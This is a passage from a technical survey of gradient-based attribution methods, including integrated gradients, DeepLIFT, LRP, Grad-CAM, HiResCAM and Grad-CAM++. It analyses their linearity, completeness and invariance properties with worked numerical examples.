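The proof takes two lines. By the chain rule, the score changes along the path at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x) - f(x') = \sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i$$

Sundararajan and colleagues require the score to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of ReLU networks. But a path can run entirely along a kink. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$, which includes the whole path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. A programmer could write this function as $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Most software sets the slope of the ReLU at zero to 0, so integrated gradients gives the attributions $(0, 1)$ for the first version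 and $(1, 0)$ for the second. Both sets of attributions sum to 1, but they differ for the same function, so implementation invariance fails.

Replacing the ReLU with the softplus function, a smooth approximation, avoids the problem because both versions then get $(1/2, 1/2)$. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows more generally that integrated gradients for networks with ReLU and max functions coincide with those for softplus approximations of the networks.

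Completeness holds for any smooth path, so it does not require the straight line. For the product $x_1 x_2$, a path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives the attributions $(0,1)$. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, though they acknowledge that averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, can too. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they propose four new sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

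### Methods that change the backward pass

The three methods so far are linear in the model, because differentiating, averaging and multiplying by fixed numbers are all linear operations. Related methods add a step that breaks linearity. Saliency maps, for example, take the absolute value of the gradient, which also hides whether a feature raises or lowers the score. When Ancona and colleagues removed the pixels with the most negative attributions from an image of a handwritten digit, the score rose. A saliency map would have marked those pixels as important without showing that they lowered the score.

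Other methods change backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients by passing a signal backward from the score to the input. At each ReLU, ordinary backpropagation lets the signal through if the unit's input was positive and blocks it otherwise. Guided backpropagation, as Nielsen and colleagues describe it, also blocks negative signals. The resulting pictures are cleaner, but the method is no longer linear in the model. At $x = 1$, guided backpropagation assigns 1 to the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and 0 to the score $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where a linear method would assign $-1$ to the second. So the guided map for the difference between two logits is generally not the difference between their guided maps.

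Guided backpropagation also violates implementation invariance. At $x = -1$, it gives the function $x$ an attribution of 1 if the network computes it directly, but 0 if the network computes it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which it misses a feature, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2))$. With $x_1 = 3$, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 2 to 0, but guided backpropagation gives $x_2$ zero at every input. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that the method partly reconstructs the input image, which has little to do with the network's decision.

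Because DeepLIFT uses ratios of changes instead of slopes, it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, such as $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(2, -1)$ in the previous section. It also violates linearity, since a linear method must give zero attributions to the zero function. If we run the two networks side by side and subtract the second output from the first, the combined network outputs zero for every input, but DeepLIFT gives it $(-0.5, 0.5)$.

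Sundararajan and colleagues say the failure occurs because the chain rule does not hold in general for such ratios. It holds when there is a single intermediate quantity, because the change in that quantity cancels, but it fails when several contributions meet at a unit, as they do in almost every network.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the score backward through the network as "relevance". Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to the unit's total. ε-LRP, a version of LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The result depends on whether the bias, the constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, receives a share of the relevance. If it receives none, the two networks above get $(1.5, -0.5)$ and $(2, -1)$, the same as with DeepLIFT. If it receives a share, as in the version that Ancona and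 colleagues analyse, both networks get $(3, -1)$, and their biases receive the remaining $-1$. So the objection that LRP violates implementation invariance holds when the bias receives no relevance, but not for ReLU networks when it receives a share.

### When the methods agree

Ancona and colleagues show that LRP and DeepLIFT both amount to multiplying a modified gradient, by the input for LRP and by the input's difference from the baseline for DeepLIFT. In ε-LRP, the modified gradient replaces the slope of each nonlinearity $h$ with $h(z)/z$, where $z$ is the unit's total input. For a ReLU, this ratio equals the slope, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative. In a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP therefore equals gradient times input, so it saturates in the same way and is linear in the model.

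With other nonlinearities, the ratio and the slope can differ greatly. For tanh at $z = 3$, the slope is about 0.01, but the ratio is about 0.33, the average slope between 0 and 3. ε-LRP can therefore avoid saturation. The sigmoid outputs 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio is about 50, compared with a slope of 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP fails to give meaningful attributions in networks with sigmoids.

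These results assume that ε is negligible and that the network does not multiply activations by each other. Ancona and colleagues use $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ to show what goes wrong when a network does multiply activations. The score at $(3, 1)$ is 2 higher than at the baseline $(0, 0)$, but their form of DeepLIFT gives attributions of $(2, 2)$, which add up to 4. Integrated gradients still add up to 2.

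They mention Grad-CAM but leave it out of their unification because it applies only to convolutional networks. Deng and colleagues also list only gradient times input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients when they summarize the result.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, add an equivalence for networks without biases. If a network has no biases and uses only ReLUs and ordinary pooling, multiplying its input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its score by the same number, so $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$. Differentiating both sides in $x_i$ gives

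$$\alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

The gradient is therefore the same everywhere on the line from zero to $x$, so its average along the line equals its value at $x$. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients then equal gradient times input. The output can saturate along this path only if the network has biases, as $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ does.

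More generally, if $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ with $k \geq 1$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline equal gradient times input divided by $k$. The product $x_1 x_2$ has $k = 2$, so at $(1,1)$ gradient times input gives $(1, 1)$ and integrated gradients give $(1/2, 1/2)$.

Hesse and colleagues trained the standard image classifiers AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-50 with and without biases. Removing the biases lowered top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the five ranked highest, from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50 and by less than one percentage point for the other two. In the networks with biases, gradient times input differed from integrated gradients by 79% to 98% on average. Without biases, the difference was at most 1.2%, which came from approximating the integral. Integrated gradients usually take about 128 gradient computations, but a network without biases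 needs only one. The drawbacks are that such a network always outputs 0 for the all-zero input and that the shortcut works only with that input as the baseline.

| Methods that coincide | Condition |
|---|---|
| ε-LRP and gradient times input | Every nonlinearity is a ReLU |
| ε-LRP and DeepLIFT from zero | No biases, and every nonlinearity outputs 0 at 0 |
| Gradient times input and integrated gradients from zero | Scaling the input by a positive number scales the score equally |
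| All four, and the removal of one feature at a time | The model is linear on the inputs in question |

All four methods agree in a ReLU network without biases, even though such a network is nonlinear. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $(3, 1)$, they all give $(3, -1)$. Removing one feature at a time gives $(2, -1)$, because without $x_1$ the score falls from 2 to 0, the lowest value a ReLU can output. So agreement among the four is not independent evidence that an explanation is right.

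Ancona and colleagues also prove that these methods predict the effect of removing every set of features only if the model is linear. For example, suppose the model is the product $x_1 x_2$ and the input is $(1,1)$. Removing either feature lowers the score by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, so no two additive attributions can match all three changes.

### Gradients of logits and of probabilities

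The methods above explain a given score, which for classifiers is often a logit. As the first section described, Srinivas and Fleuret argue that adding any function $g(x)$ to all logits leaves the probabilities unchanged. Choosing $g = -z_1$ makes the first logit zero for every input. The gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients for that logit are then all zero, although the classifier's predictions and confidence stay the same. Implementation invariance does not prevent this, since the original and modified networks compute the same probabilities but different logits.

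A logit's gradient correctly describes the logit, but it does not by itself explain why the model chose one class over another, because a feature that raises every logit equally has no effect on that choice.

Logit gradients can be arbitrary, but they often look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit works as an unnormalized log-density, which measures how typical an image is of its class, so its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical. To test this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, they trained one network to make this implicit density match the data better and another to make it match worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured accuracy. The first network kept more of its accuracy than an ordinary one, and the second kept less.

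A network trained only to have small gradients did about as well as the first network, so smoothness may explain part of the effect. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients or, if they cannot, to use networks trained in one of these two ways.

The shift leaves probabilities unchanged, so it does not affect their gradients, and it cancels out of the difference between two logits. Lerma and Lucas also tried the gradient of $\log y_c$, where $y_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and for Grad-CAM they saw almost no difference from the gradient of $y_c$. This is expected because the two gradients at a single input differ only by the factor $1/y_c$, which rescaling the heatmap removes. They did see a difference along a path, where $y_c$ changes.

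Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, reproduce Wang and Wang's method for comparing a class with all the others. The method subtracts an average of the other logits' gradients from the gradient of the class's logit, with more weight on more probable classes. The result is the gradient of the log-odds, $\log \frac{y_c}{1 - y_c}$, where $y_c$ is the class's probability. It equals the gradient of $y_c$ divided by $y_c(1 - y_c)$, so it has the same pattern as that gradient without the factor that vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes, the log-odds is the difference between the two logits.

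In one experiment, Eriksson and colleagues slightly changed the pixels of images in the direction of each explanation. Following the contrastive explanation raised the probability of the class, while following the logit gradient raised its logit. This is nearly guaranteed, since each explanation is the gradient of the quantity that increased.

Their second experiment, which is more informative, used a bird classifier and images for which at least two species were plausible according to the network. When only the top two species were compared, the second had an average probability of 0.288. They then blurred everything except the regions that Grad-CAM, without its rectification, marked as positive for the second species. The second species' probability rose to 0.461 with maps computed from logits and to 0.759 with maps computed from probabilities.

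Probability gradients can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, high-frequency oscillation to the training loss barely changes the loss but can greatly change its gradient. The oscillation changes the probabilities slightly, whereas the logit shift does not change them at all.

### Repairing the backward pass in transformers

The equivalences above do not cover transformers, which multiply activations by each other and rescale them. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe three problems these operations cause and change the backward pass to correct each one.

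The first problem is double counting. An attention layer computes each attention score, the number that goes into the softmax, as a product of two vectors called the query and the key, which can both depend on the same input. In their example, the input is 3, the query is $4 \times 3 = 12$ and the key is $5 \times 3 = 15$, so the score is 180. Gradient times input gives 360, twice the score. The score equals $20x^2$, so this is the case $k = 2$ from Hesse and colleagues, and Edin and colleagues likewise halve the gradient at such products. But halving would give the wrong answer if the key came from a different token that stayed the same. Setting the input to zero would still change the score by 180, but the halved estimate would be 90.

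The second problem is layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. Doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged, so $k = 0$. The gradient times input scores for the vector that enters the last normalization before the logits therefore add up to zero, whatever the logit is. Edin and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant in the backward pass. *Playing the network backward* (2026) treats both the mean and the standard deviation as constants there.

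The third problem is the softmax in the attention layer. Suppose two tokens each have an attention weight of about 0.5 and the same value vector. Lowering the attention score of either one moves weight to the other, so the output stays the same, and only lowering both has an effect. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. If $a_j$ is the attention score of token $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight and $g_j$ the slope of the logit $z$ in that weight, then

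$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

This is close to zero whenever the tokens with large weights have similar $g$, even if those tokens matter a lot together. The correction recomputes the softmax in the backward pass with a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly and brings in tokens with different $g$. Edin and colleagues chose this correction because, in experiments, it best approximated the effect of removing several scores at once. *Playing the network backward* instead treats the attention weights as constants, so no importance flows through the computation that produced them.

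The corrections by Edin and colleagues depend on the forward pass but not on the logit being explained. Within one network, the attributions for the difference between two logits therefore still equal the difference between their attributions. But the corrections also depend on where the network multiplies and normalizes, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions, as with DeepLIFT.

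Edin and colleagues reported the best results at the time on a benchmark that tests whether a method finds the components of a language model responsible for a behaviour, such as answering multiple-choice questions. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a method that learns a ranking of the components by training. It scored 5.6 on the public leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, and beat every gradient method they tested, including the one by Edin and colleagues. The paper proves that the first training step computes gradient times input at a partly masked input, and that the average result of one step is a weighted form of integrated gradients, so the gain over those two methods comes from the later steps.

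## Grad-CAM and where its linearity ends

Grad-CAM works like gradient times input, but on the activations of a hidden layer instead of the pixels. It also averages the gradients over positions, then processes the result for display. The averaging is linear, although it can credit the wrong part of an image. The display steps make Grad-CAM nonlinear in the model.

### From gradients to a heat map

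Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, explain a score $y$, usually the logit of one class, at one convolutional layer, usually the last. They prefer the last one because its channels respond to complex patterns such as object parts but still record where each pattern occurs, which fully connected layers do not. Let $A^k_p$ be the activation of channel $k$ at position $p$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has a grid of 14 × 14 positions, so $Z = 196$. The method has six steps:

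1. Backpropagate from the score to the layer to get the gradients $G^k_p = \partial y / \partial A^k_p$.
2. Average each channel's gradients over all positions, which gives one weight per channel.
3. Multiply each feature map by its channel's weight and add up the results.
4. Replace negative totals with zero (rectification).
5. Rescale the map so that its largest value is 1.
6. Enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid cells.

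Steps 1 to 3 produce unrectified Grad-CAM, which Fanale calls GradCAM-lin:

$$L_p = \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_p, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_q G^k_q$$

Grad-CAM generalizes an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), from *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). CAM applies only to networks that end in global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its average, followed by one linear layer. The score is then

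$$y = \sum_k w_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p A^k_p \right) + b$$

where $w_k$ is the class's weight for channel $k$ and $b$ is the bias. The CAM map is $\sum_k w_k A^k_p$ and needs no gradients. A network with a different ending has to be rebuilt and retrained first. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, this raised the top-1 classification error of VGG16 from 30.38% to 33.40%.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, omit the averaging in step 2 and multiply each activation by its own gradient:

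$$\mathrm{HiResCAM}_p = \sum_k G^k_p A^k_p$$

This is gradient times input with the layer's activations as the input, added up over channels.

### When the three methods coincide

If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient in the last convolutional layer is $G^k_p = w_k / Z$ at every position. Its average is therefore $\alpha_k = w_k / Z$, and unrectified Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both equal the CAM map divided by $Z$. Rescaling the maps removes the factor $1/Z$, so all three methods produce the same picture. Draelos and Carin point out that ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets all end this way.

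Selvaraju and colleagues state that $\alpha_k = w_k$ in this case, without the factor $1/Z$. That would be exact if pooling summed the activations instead of averaging them, and the 2015 CAM paper does define pooling as a sum.

In such a network, unrectified Grad-CAM also adds up to the score minus the bias:

$$\sum_p L_p = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_p \sum_k w_k A^k_p = y - b$$

For example, take one channel with two positions, activations $(2, 4)$, $w = 1$ and $b = 0.5$. The score is 3.5 and the map is $(1, 2)$, which adds up to 3, the score minus the bias. The bias is the score when all activations are zero, so the map satisfies completeness with zero activations as the baseline. Integrated gradients instead uses an image as the baseline, and there may be no image for which every activation in the layer is zero.

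### Unrectified Grad-CAM is linear in the head

Hold the image, the layer and the feature extractor (the part of the network before the layer) fixed. The activations are then constants, and only the head can vary. For two heads $g$ and $h$ and any numbers $\lambda$ and $\mu$,

$$L_p(\lambda g + \mu h) = \sum_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_q \frac{\partial (\lambda g + \mu h)}{\partial A^k_q} \right) A^k_p = \lambda L_p(g) + \mu L_p(h)$$

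The proof does not depend on the head's architecture, so the head may contain any number of nonlinear layers. The same argument, without averaging the gradients, proves that HiResCAM is linear in the head.

All the class logits of a network are computed from the same feature maps, so subtracting one logit's unrectified Grad-CAM map from another's gives the map for the difference between the two logits. Linearity also extends to two separate networks if their chosen layers have grids of the same size. We can treat the feature maps of both networks as channels of a single layer, and the unrectified Grad-CAM map for the sum of their scores is then the sum of their individual unrectified maps.

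Grad-CAM's linearity requires a fixed feature extractor because each term of $L_p$ is a gradient from the head times an activation from the extractor. If the head is linear without a bias, doubling both its weights and the activations quadruples the score and the map.

### What the display steps destroy

Suppose that at some position the aggregate $L_p$ is $+3$ for one score and $-2$ for another. The rectified values are 3 and 0, which add up to 3, but the aggregate for the sum of the scores is 1, which rectifies to 1. In general, the sum of the rectified maps is too large by the smaller of the two magnitudes if the aggregates have opposite signs, and there is no error if they have the same sign.

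Fanale uses a single score to prove that linearity fails. Multiplying the score by $-1$ changes an aggregate of 3 to $-3$, which rectification sets to 0, whereas a linear method would give $-3$. Rectification has no effect if all the aggregates are non-negative, which is guaranteed when all the activations and channel weights are non-negative.

Rectified Grad-CAM keeps two properties weaker than linearity. It is positively homogeneous, so multiplying the score by a positive number multiplies the map by the same number. It is also subadditive, so at every position the map for a sum of scores is at most the sum of their individual maps.

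We can even recover the linear map by running the method twice, because every number satisfies

$$L_p = \mathrm{ReLU}(L_p) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-L_p)$$

The second term is the rectified map for the score $-y$. Selvaraju and colleagues compute this map, which they call a counterfactual explanation, to find regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. If the aggregates at two positions are $(3, -2)$, the map for $y$ is $(3, 0)$ and the map for $-y$ is $(0, 2)$. Subtracting the second map from the first recovers $(3, -2)$.

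Selvaraju and colleagues rectify the Grad-CAM map to show only the features that raise the score, and they expect negative regions to belong to other classes. They also found that maps without rectification sometimes highlight more than the desired class and are worse at locating objects. Rectification therefore makes sense for finding the object, but it leaves blank the regions that lower the score, which are also part of the score's explanation.

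Dividing the rectified map by its largest value loses more information. This rescaling removes the overall magnitude, as it does for input gradients, so also running the method on $-y$ no longer recovers the aggregates. For example, aggregates of $(3, -2)$ give rescaled maps of $(1, 0)$ for $y$ and $(0, 1)$ for $-y$, and their difference, $(1, -1)$, does not preserve the ratio of 3 to 2. A program can keep the scale by storing each map's largest value. If every aggregate is negative, the rectified map is zero everywhere, so rescaling would divide by zero.

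One experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues depends on the scale of the maps. They tested whether a map's highest point falls on the object, and treated a class as absent if the map's largest value was below a threshold. Rescaling each map to a maximum of 1 would have made it impossible to identify absent classes this way.

Some programs use min-max rescaling, which subtracts the smallest value before dividing by the range. On an unrectified map, this also moves the zero point. The maps $(1, 2)$ and $(-5, 5)$ both become $(0, 1)$, so a position that raises the score can look the same as one that lowers it.

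Enlarging the map is linear, since each pixel is a fixed weighted average of nearby cells, but the result depends on whether the map is rectified before or after it is enlarged. Halfway between two cells with aggregates 3 and $-2$, rectifying first gives 1.5, while enlarging first gives 0.5.

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. Both factors double when the score doubles, so their product quadruples. The method is therefore not even positively homogeneous of degree 1 before rescaling.

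### A head that depends on one position

Without rectification and rescaling, Grad-CAM is linear, but it can still attribute the score to the wrong positions. Take one channel with two positions, activations $(2, 4)$, and a linear head with weights $(1, 0)$ and no bias. The score is $1 \cdot 2 + 0 \cdot 4 = 2$, and position 2 has no effect on it because its weight is 0.

HiResCAM gives $(2, 0)$. Unrectified Grad-CAM averages the gradients $(1, 0)$ to $1/2$ and gives $(1, 2)$. These values add up to 3, but the score is 2, and the position with no effect gets twice as much attribution as the one that produces the whole score. So at this layer, unrectified Grad-CAM violates both completeness and sensitivity.

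The head weights $(0, 1)$ and $(1/2, 1/2)$ also give the map $(1, 2)$, although their scores are 4 and 3. The head $(1, -1)$ has a score of $-2$ and a map that is zero everywhere. This is consistent with linearity, which relates the maps of different heads but does not require those maps to differ.

As Draelos and Carin describe, the general problem is that Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single number, so it can only scale the map's pattern or flip its sign. With one channel, no such method can turn $(2, 4)$ into $(2, 0)$. With several channels, even the signs can be wrong. Suppose we add a second channel with activations $(3, 2)$ and head weights $(-1/2, -1/2)$. HiResCAM then gives $(1/2, -1)$, while unrectified Grad-CAM gives its negative, $(-1/2, 1)$. After rectification, HiResCAM marks only the first position and Grad-CAM marks only the second.

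The totals of the two maps are related by

$$\sum_p L_p = \sum_p \mathrm{HiResCAM}_p - Z \sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(G^k, A^k)$$

where the covariance measures whether a channel's gradients tend to be larger at positions where its activations are larger. In the one-channel example it is $-1/2$, so Grad-CAM's total is too large by 1. Global average pooling makes the gradients constant within each channel, so the covariances are zero.

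*Axiom-based Grad-CAM* (2020) introduces two axioms for CAM methods, sensitivity and conservation, along with a variant called XGrad-CAM. Its channel weight is an average of the gradients in which positions with larger activations count for more:

$$\alpha_k^{X} = \frac{\sum_p G^k_p A^k_p}{\sum_p A^k_p}$$

In the one-channel example, the XGrad-CAM weight is $2/6$ and the map is $(2/3, 4/3)$. The map sums to the score of 2, but the position with no effect gets twice as much as the other. This happens because XGrad-CAM gives each channel the right total and then distributes it over positions in proportion to the activations, whether or not they affect the score. Before rectification, XGrad-CAM is also linear in the head, because the activations in the formula are fixed. A method can therefore be linear and sum to the score while giving most of its attribution to a position that has no effect.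 After rescaling, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM both display $(0.5, 1)$ in this example.

The code that Fu, Hu and colleagues published with XGrad-CAM checks that the class score equals the sum of the gradients times the activations, plus a bias term. In a network with ReLUs, this bias term can be large. For example, the head $\max(0, A_1 + A_2 - 5)$ has a score of 1 at activations $(2, 4)$. Both gradients are 1, so the gradients times the activations sum to 6 and the bias term is $-5$.

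### Is Grad-CAM a Taylor expansion?

Fanale states that unrectified Grad-CAM corresponds precisely to the first-order Taylor expansion of the score around zero activations. The terms of that expansion are products of a gradient and an activation:

$$y \approx y\big|_{A=0} + \sum_{k,p} G^k_p A^k_p$$

With activations $(2, 4)$ and head weights $(1, 0)$, the Taylor terms are 2 and 0, which form the HiResCAM map, not the Grad-CAM map of $(1, 2)$. The claim fails because the Taylor terms pair each gradient with the activation at the same position, whereas Grad-CAM pairs it with the activations at all positions. Fanale says that averaging the Taylor terms over positions produces the Grad-CAM map, but their average here is the single number 1, not a map with the values 1 and 2.

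If the head is linear, HiResCAM is the first-order expansion of the score around zero activations. This does not hold in general for a nonlinear head, because that expansion uses the gradients at zero, while Grad-CAM and HiResCAM use the gradients at the actual activations. For example, the head $\max(0, A_1 + A_2 - 5)$ gives a score of 1 at activations $(2, 4)$. Its gradients at zero activations are zero, so the expansion around zero predicts a score of 0. HiResCAM gives $(2, 4)$, a total of 6. With a nonlinear head, HiResCAM is the first-order expansion around the actual activations, used to estimate how far the score would fall if all activations were zero.

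Draelos and Carin therefore limit their guarantee to the last convolutional layer of networks that end in one fully connected layer, where each entry of the HiResCAM map is one position's contribution to the score. They claim no such guarantee for Grad-CAM or HiResCAM in other networks. The HiResCAM map still sums to the score for a deeper head if the head's only nonlinearities are ReLUs and it has no biases, by the scaling argument that Hesse and colleagues applied to whole networks.

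### Deriving the maps from Shapley values

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* starts from the same expansion around the actual activations. It treats each position, with all its channels, as a player in a cooperative game, and removes a player by setting its activations to zero. Computing exact Shapley values would require running the head on every subset of positions, so the paper replaces the head with its first-order approximation. Under this approximation, adding position $p$ changes the score by $\sum_k G^k_p A^k_p$, whichever other positions are present. The Shapley value averages this change over all orders of adding positions, so it equals the HiResCAM value at $p$.

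The result depends on how close the head is to linear. For the head $\max(0, A_1 + A_2 - 5)$ at $(2, 4)$, each position alone gives a score of 0 and both together give 1, so the exact Shapley values are $(1/2, 1/2)$, far from the HiResCAM map of $(2, 4)$. Where the approximation is good, Shapley values add little, because removing one position at a time gives the same attributions, as it does for any linear model.

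The paper also presents the result as a foundation for Grad-CAM, but the derivation supports Grad-CAM only at the layer just before global average pooling, where it coincides with HiResCAM. For other layers, the paper classifies Grad-CAM as "content reserved", meaning that it averages the gradients to keep more of the feature maps' spatial pattern. It argues that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while activations preserve the structure of the image. This may be a sensible engineering choice, but the paper acknowledges that it can sacrifice the link to Shapley values. For example, with activations $(2, 4)$ and head weights $(1, 0)$, the Shapley values are $(2, 0)$, but Grad-CAM gives $(1, 2)$, which does not approximate them.

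The paper also derives a second-order version, which corrects the gradients using the matrix $H$ of second derivatives:

$$\phi_p = \sum_k \left( G^k_p - \tfrac{1}{2} \big[A^\top H\big]^k_p \right) A^k_p$$

For the head $A_1 A_2$ at activations $(1, 1)$, HiResCAM gives $(1, 1)$, while the corrected formula gives the exact Shapley values, $(1/2, 1/2)$. The correction is exact for any quadratic head and needs only one extra backward pass. However, the paper's ShapleyCAM method averages the corrected gradients over positions, as Grad-CAM does, so its values are generally not Shapley values. The version without averaging is called ShapleyCAM-H.

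The correction also has no effect when explaining a logit if the rest of the network is piecewise linear, as with ReLUs, because the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The paper instead explains the logit plus the logarithm of the class's probability, whose logarithm term has nonzero second derivatives. This may be why gains in standard networks are so small. For ResNet-50 at the layer before pooling, ShapleyCAM scored 78.77 on a combined measure of explanation quality, compared with 78.64 for Grad-CAM and 48.77 for random channel weights.

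Because the total at a position is its Shapley value, the paper argues for rectifying that total rather than the gradients that go into it.

### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

Some variants do rectify the gradients. The best known is Grad-CAM++, which its designers proposed for images where a class appears in several places. It multiplies each positive gradient by a factor of its own before adding them up:

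$$w_k = \sum_p a^k_p \, \mathrm{ReLU}(G^k_p), \qquad a^k_p = \frac{1}{2 + G^k_p \sum_q A^k_q}$$

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, examine the derivation of the factors $a^k_p$. The designers of Grad-CAM++ require the score to equal the sum over channels of $w_k$ times the channel's total activation. This gives one equation per class, with an unknown for every position in every channel, so there are infinitely many solutions. To pick one, the designers differentiate both sides as if the factors were constants, although they depend on the activations. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $ax = x^2$ for $a$ by differentiating both sides and concluding that $a = 2x$, when the answer is $a = x$.

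Another weak step in the derivation is the assumption that the score is the exponential of the logit, $e^{S}$, on the grounds that any smooth increasing function would do. But $e^{\lambda S}$ is also smooth and increasing for any positive $\lambda$, and the resulting formula depends on $\lambda$. In the example with activations $(2, 4)$ and head weights $(1, 0)$, the factor at position 1 is $1/(2 + 6\lambda)$, which is $1/8$ for $\lambda = 1$ and $1/14$ for $\lambda = 2$.

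In practice this matters little, because the factors hardly vary. On a sample image in the last convolutional layer of VGG16, most lay between 0.48 and 0.53, and results for 10,000 further images were similar. If all the factors are about $1/2$, each channel's weight in Grad-CAM++ is about half the sum of its positive gradients, and rescaling the heatmap removes the constant. The result is nearly the same as Grad-CAM with each gradient rectified before averaging, which Lerma and Lucas call Grad-CAM⁺.

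They tested this on 4,219 images that VGG16 classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. They multiplied each image by its heat map, ran the network on the result, and compared the probabilities of the correct class. With maps computed from probabilities, Grad-CAM⁺ retained 1.25 times as much probability as Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM++ retained 1.27 times as much. With maps computed from logits, the ratios were 1.16 and 1.24. So Grad-CAM⁺ and Grad-CAM++ are nearly equivalent for probabilities and less so for logits, and most of the advantage of Grad-CAM++ over Grad-CAM comes from dropping the negative gradients.

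Lerma and Lucas also object that the factors are numerically unstable because the denominator can come close to zero, and they observed factors as extreme as $-1{,}398{,}101$. This objection seems weaker than the others. When the activations come from a ReLU, the denominator can approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and there the rectification multiplies the factor by zero.

Rectifying the gradients breaks linearity before the final rectification does. With activations $(2, 4)$ and head weights $(1, -1)$, the score is $-2$ and unrectified Grad-CAM gives $(0, 0)$. Grad-CAM⁺ averages only the positive gradient and gives $(1, 2)$, which marks both positions as support for the class. If the activations are non-negative, subtracting the map for $-y$ from the map for $y$ restores unrectified Grad-CAM. This does not work for Grad-CAM++, because its weighting factors depend on the size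 of the gradients. With the same activations, doubling the head weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 0)$ changes the Grad-CAM++ map from $(1/4, 1/2)$ to $(2/7, 4/7)$, so the method is not even positively homogeneous.

Anyone who relies on the algebra should check the code, because Lerma and Lucas found implementations of Grad-CAM⁺ that simply bear the name "Grad-CAM".

The table compares the methods before their final rectification, for activations $(2, 4)$, head weights $(1, 0)$ and a score of 2.

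| Method | What multiplies the activation $A^k_p$ | Map | Total | Linear in the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | The channel's weight $w_k$ in the final linear layer | Not applicable, as there is no pooling | – | Yes |
| Unrectified Grad-CAM | The channel's average gradient | $(1, 2)$ | 3 | Yes |
| HiResCAM | The gradient at the same position | $(2, 0)$ | 2 | Yes |
| XGrad-CAM | The channel's average gradient, weighted by activation | $(2/3, 4/3)$ | 2 | Yes |
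| Grad-CAM⁺ | The channel's average positive gradient | $(1, 2)$ | 3 | No |
| Grad-CAM++ | The sum of the channel's positive gradients times their factors | $(1/4, 1/2)$ | 3/4 | No |

### The same function with a different map

The linearity proof assumes a fixed layer and feature extractor, and changing either can change the map. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps distinguish classes less well at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, the maps changed little between most adjacent layers but more where the network downsamples.

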